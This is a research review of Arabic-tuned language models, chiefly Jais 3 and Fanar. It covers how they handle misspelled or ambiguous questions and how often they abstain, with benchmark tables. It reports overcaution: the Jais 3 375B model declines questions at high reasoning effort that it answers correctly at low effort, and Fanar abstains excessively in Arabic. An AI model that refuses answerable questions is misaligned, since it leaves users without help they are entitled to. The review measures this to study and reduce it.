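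### Misspellings in the training data of Jais 3

*Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) describes six open-weight models tuned for Arabic, with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Each started from a finished K2 Horizon model of the same size. The developers trained them further on Arabic and English text, fine-tuned them on example answers, reduced their tendency to repeat themselves endlessly, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. To limit forgetting, they mixed in K2 Horizon's own training data, which made up a quarter of the fine-tuning text.

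They also prepared two sets of examples for misspelled questions. One was meant to teach the models to answer the intended question when they could work it out, and the other to ask for clarification when they could not.

The recoverable set began with 1,392 prompts written by native speakers. Of these, 893 contained false premises or misspellings, including missing dots on letters, words run together and dialect mixed into formal Arabic. The other 499 were moral or practical dilemmas. A Gemma model wrote variants of the prompts and answered them, and three other models checked whether each answer addressed the intended question. The resulting 5,131 examples went into the fine-tuning data.

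The developers created this set because an earlier Jais model handled most altered questions well but struggled when a misspelling formed another real word, as when "shoes" becomes "shows" in English. In a question about the physical benefits of fasting, changing one letter turned the Arabic word for "fasting" into "the hunter", and the model described the benefits of hunting.

The ambiguous set contained 10,000 prompts, half in English and half in Arabic, with two answers to each. One prompt asked for a comparison of start-up growth in Riyadh and "Duba". The writer could have meant Dubai or the Saudi town of Duba, so a model that silently picks one may answer the wrong question. The developers told the Gemma model that wrote the answers to assume the most likely meaning when that was safe, and to ask for clarification when a wrong guess could make the answer unhelpful. They left errors with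 an obvious correction, such as "teh" for "the", out of the set.

They did not use the ambiguous set in the final fine-tuning because "the final model no longer showed this weakness". They give no figures for this, so it's hard to judge how often the model asks for clarification, or how often it asks when the meaning is clear.

The set still shows how developers could avoid the trade-off. Training only on recoverable errors teaches a model to treat every strange input as answerable, and adding ambiguous errors can teach it to tell the two kinds apart. Asking the user to clarify is also often better than refusing, since one more word may settle the meaning.

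The recoverable examples made up only 0.007% of the fine-tuning text, so they may have had little effect by themselves. The models saw far more informal writing during the earlier further pretraining, when about 16% of the text was Arabic in Latin letters, a style with no standard spelling that many people use in messages. *Jais 3* doesn't appear to compare K2 Horizon with the tuned models on clean and misspelled questions, so the effect of either kind of text on robustness hasn't been measured.

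### How often Jais 3 abstains

The developers did measure abstention. They used SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 questions about obscure facts, in English and in an Arabic translation. A model had to answer from memory, without searching the web. They report what they call the non-hallucination rate:

- Non-hallucination rate = abstentions ÷ (abstentions + wrong answers)

With high-effort reasoning, the Jais 3 models abstained instead of guessing on 68% to 84% of the Arabic questions they failed to answer correctly, and on 80% to 94% of the English ones. The median for the other open-weight models was 5% in Arabic and 4% in English.

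The table shows the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions for the Arabic questions, calculated from the published rates and F-scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Non-hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 7B (open-weight) | 29 | 308 | 663 | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open-weight) | 103 | 858 | 39 | 4% |
| Jais 3 375B (open-weight) | 54 | 220 | 726 | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open-weight) | 528 | 465 | 7 | 1% |
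| Claude Sonnet 5 (proprietary) | 249 | 445 | 306 | 41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (proprietary) | 722 | 274 | 4 | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (proprietary) | 729 | 271 | 0 | 0% |

Abstention made a large difference among the small models. Jais 3 7B gave 550 fewer wrong answers than Qwen3.5-9B and only 74 fewer right ones. Against the strongest proprietary models, the benefit was much smaller than one would expect from the non-hallucination rates. Jais 3 375B gave 54 fewer wrong answers than GPT-5.6 Sol, but 668 fewer right ones. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined to answer, but it answered so many questions correctly that there were few left to get wrong.

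Abstention varied as much among open-weight models as among proprietary ones, so the results don't support a general claim that proprietary models are better at abstaining. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained fairly often, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash almost never did. Gemma 4 E2B, a small general-purpose open-weight model from Google, had a non-hallucination rate of 85% in Arabic, slightly higher than any Jais 3 model. Earlier Arabic-centred models such as Jais 2 70B and ALLaM 7B scored about 5%, so tuning or building a model for Arabic neither guarantees nor prevents abstention.

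Reasoning effort made more difference than either. With low-effort reasoning, the rate for every Jais 3 model fell below 3% on both versions of the test. The models' F-scores also rose, which means they got more questions right. For the 375B model in Arabic, the rise implies at least 84 right answers instead of 54. At high effort it therefore failed on at least 30 questions that it got right at low effort. It may have answered some of these wrongly, but it abstained more than three times as often as it gave a wrong answer, so many were probably false rejections.

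All the SimpleQA-Verified questions have answers, so the test measures whether a model recognises gaps in its knowledge, not whether it rejects unsupported tasks. HalluScore, an Arabic test, comes closer to measuring such rejection. Of its 621 questions, 266 assume something false or have no possible answer, and a good model should point this out instead of playing along. Jais 3 375B got 70.9% of all the questions right, compared with 72.1% for Claude, 82.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86.0% for Gemini. The proprietary models that abstained least on obscure facts did best on HalluScore. These scores also include the ordinary questions, so some of the lead may come from greater knowledge.

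### Whether Arabic tuning caused the abstention

The main factuality results leave out K2 Horizon, so they can't show whether Arabic tuning raised or lowered abstention. The Jais 3 models may have inherited their abstention behaviour. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the original family's developers trained the 375B model with reinforcement learning on "instruction following with abstention" and the other models with adapted versions of that training.

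The Arabic tuning could also have contributed to the models' tendency to abstain. Some of the questions about long documents had "the context does not determine the answer" as the correct option. The further pretraining also included examples in which an agent searched Wikipedia for facts that a model had got wrong. The Jais developers say they did not isolate which part of the training led the models to abstain.

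All six Jais 3 models had a lower non-hallucination rate in Arabic than in English, as the trade-off would predict. For the 375B model, the rates were 77% and 94%. If tuning made Arabic questions more familiar to the models, they might guess more readily in Arabic. But Claude Sonnet 5, which is not Arabic-tuned, had an even larger gap, with 41% in Arabic and 63% in English. The cause may therefore be something about the translated questions, and K2 Horizon may have had the same gap before tuning.

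The developers also tried to avoid training the models only on requests to refuse. For sensitive topics, they took 1,761 prompts that an earlier model had handled badly and generated harmful versions to refuse and harmless versions to answer. On XSTest, an English test that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones such as how to kill a Python process, the six models handled 88% to 94% correctly. The method would also suit training a model to decline out-of-scope requests, although that is a different task from refusing harmful ones. For example, a shop could pair a question about antibiotics for a blister with one about shoes that prevent blisters.

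Researchers could settle much of this with existing models. The Jais Team has released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from each training stage, and K2 Horizon is also public. Researchers could test the original model and every checkpoint on the same clean, misspelled and unanswerable Arabic questions to see whether noise robustness and rejection move in opposite directions, and at which stage.

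### Abstention on Islamic questions

Religious rulings are a hard test of abstention, because a confident wrong answer can mislead someone about an obligation. For *Sacred or Synthetic?*, Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (2025) wrote 120 questions about Islamic practice and collected the answers of the four main Sunni schools of law. The schools sometimes disagree, so a model has to give the ruling of the school named in the question. For example, two schools approve of a funeral prayer for an absent person and two do not.

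One study tested abstention in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Fanar, an Arabic-centred open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, using 48 questions in Arabic and 48 in English. Each model received both a basic and a strict prompt. The basic prompt instructed the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt. The strict prompt added further warnings, including that the user would go to prison if the model made a mistake.

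Under the strict prompt in Arabic, the Arabic-centred model Fanar abstained on 84% of questions. Of the two proprietary models, Gemini abstained on 90% and GPT-4o on 38%.

Accuracy on the answered questions is hard to compare, because Fanar answered only about 8 of the 48 and Gemini about 5. Atif and colleagues report that Fanar gave a higher proportion of correct answers and a lower proportion of wrong ones than Gemini, but one or two different answers could reverse that order. GPT-4o answered about 30 questions and got 30% of the full set wrong, so slightly over half of its answers were right.

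Fanar probably abstained too often in Arabic. When it had to answer every question in the full set, it got 28% fully correct. Under the strict prompt it answered only 16%, so it must have declined some questions it could have answered, assuming the 48 questions were typical of the full set. That loss might be acceptable on a scholar's website, since the user can still ask a person.

In English, Fanar did almost the opposite. Under the strict prompt, it abstained on 4% of questions, answered 54% wrongly and answered 42% correctly. It had abstained on 25% under the basic prompt, so the added warnings seem to have made it less cautious, although the difference is only about ten questions. Fanar is an Arabic-centred model, yet it abstained 21 times as often in Arabic as in English, which suggests that tuning for a language does not always weaken abstention in that language.

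That result counts against a simple version of the trade-off, but it doesn't show that Arabic tuning improved abstention. Gemma 2 9B would make a good comparison, because Fanar's developers built their 9-billion-parameter model from it. Atif and colleagues gave the abstention prompts only to the three most accurate models, however, and the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which got 6% of the Arabic questions fully correct, wasn't among them. Gemini also abstained much more in Arabic than in English under the basic prompt (90% against 20%), so the difference between languages isn't specific to Arabic-centred models.

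The paper also doesn't specify whether Fanar could look up Islamic texts. Fanar's developers offer a service that does this, and if the test used it, retrieval could have affected both the model's accuracy and how often it abstained. If the test used only the downloadable model, the results reflect its training and the prompt.

GPT-4o generated the study's question-and-answer pairs, which people then checked, and judged the models' answers, including its own. Its agreement with human judges was only moderate in Arabic. This matters more for the comparison of correct answers than for abstention, which Atif and colleagues counted only when a model replied "I don't know".

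### What each study measured

The table includes the tests above and the closest earlier ones. "Both" means that the study measured both noise robustness and rejection on at least one model.

| Study | Language | Noise | Rejection | Both | Matched base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mibayashi and Ohshima | Japanese | Yes | No | No | Yes, for GPT-OSS-20B |
| Okewunmi and colleagues | Yorùbá and English | Yes | No | No | No |
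| Ha and colleagues | Vietnamese | Yes | No | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | 12 languages | Yes | No | No | Yes, but for general instruction tuning |
| *Jais 3* | Arabic and English | Training examples only | Yes, mainly on obscure facts | No | Not in the main abstention results |
| Atif and colleagues | Arabic and English | No | Yes | No | For accuracy only |
| *From Language to Action in Arabic* | Arabic | No | Yes, for unneeded tool calls | No | Yes |
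| Huang and colleagues | Up to 42 languages | No | Confidence only | No | Yes, but for general instruction tuning |
| *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* | English | Yes, from speech recognition | Yes | Yes | No |
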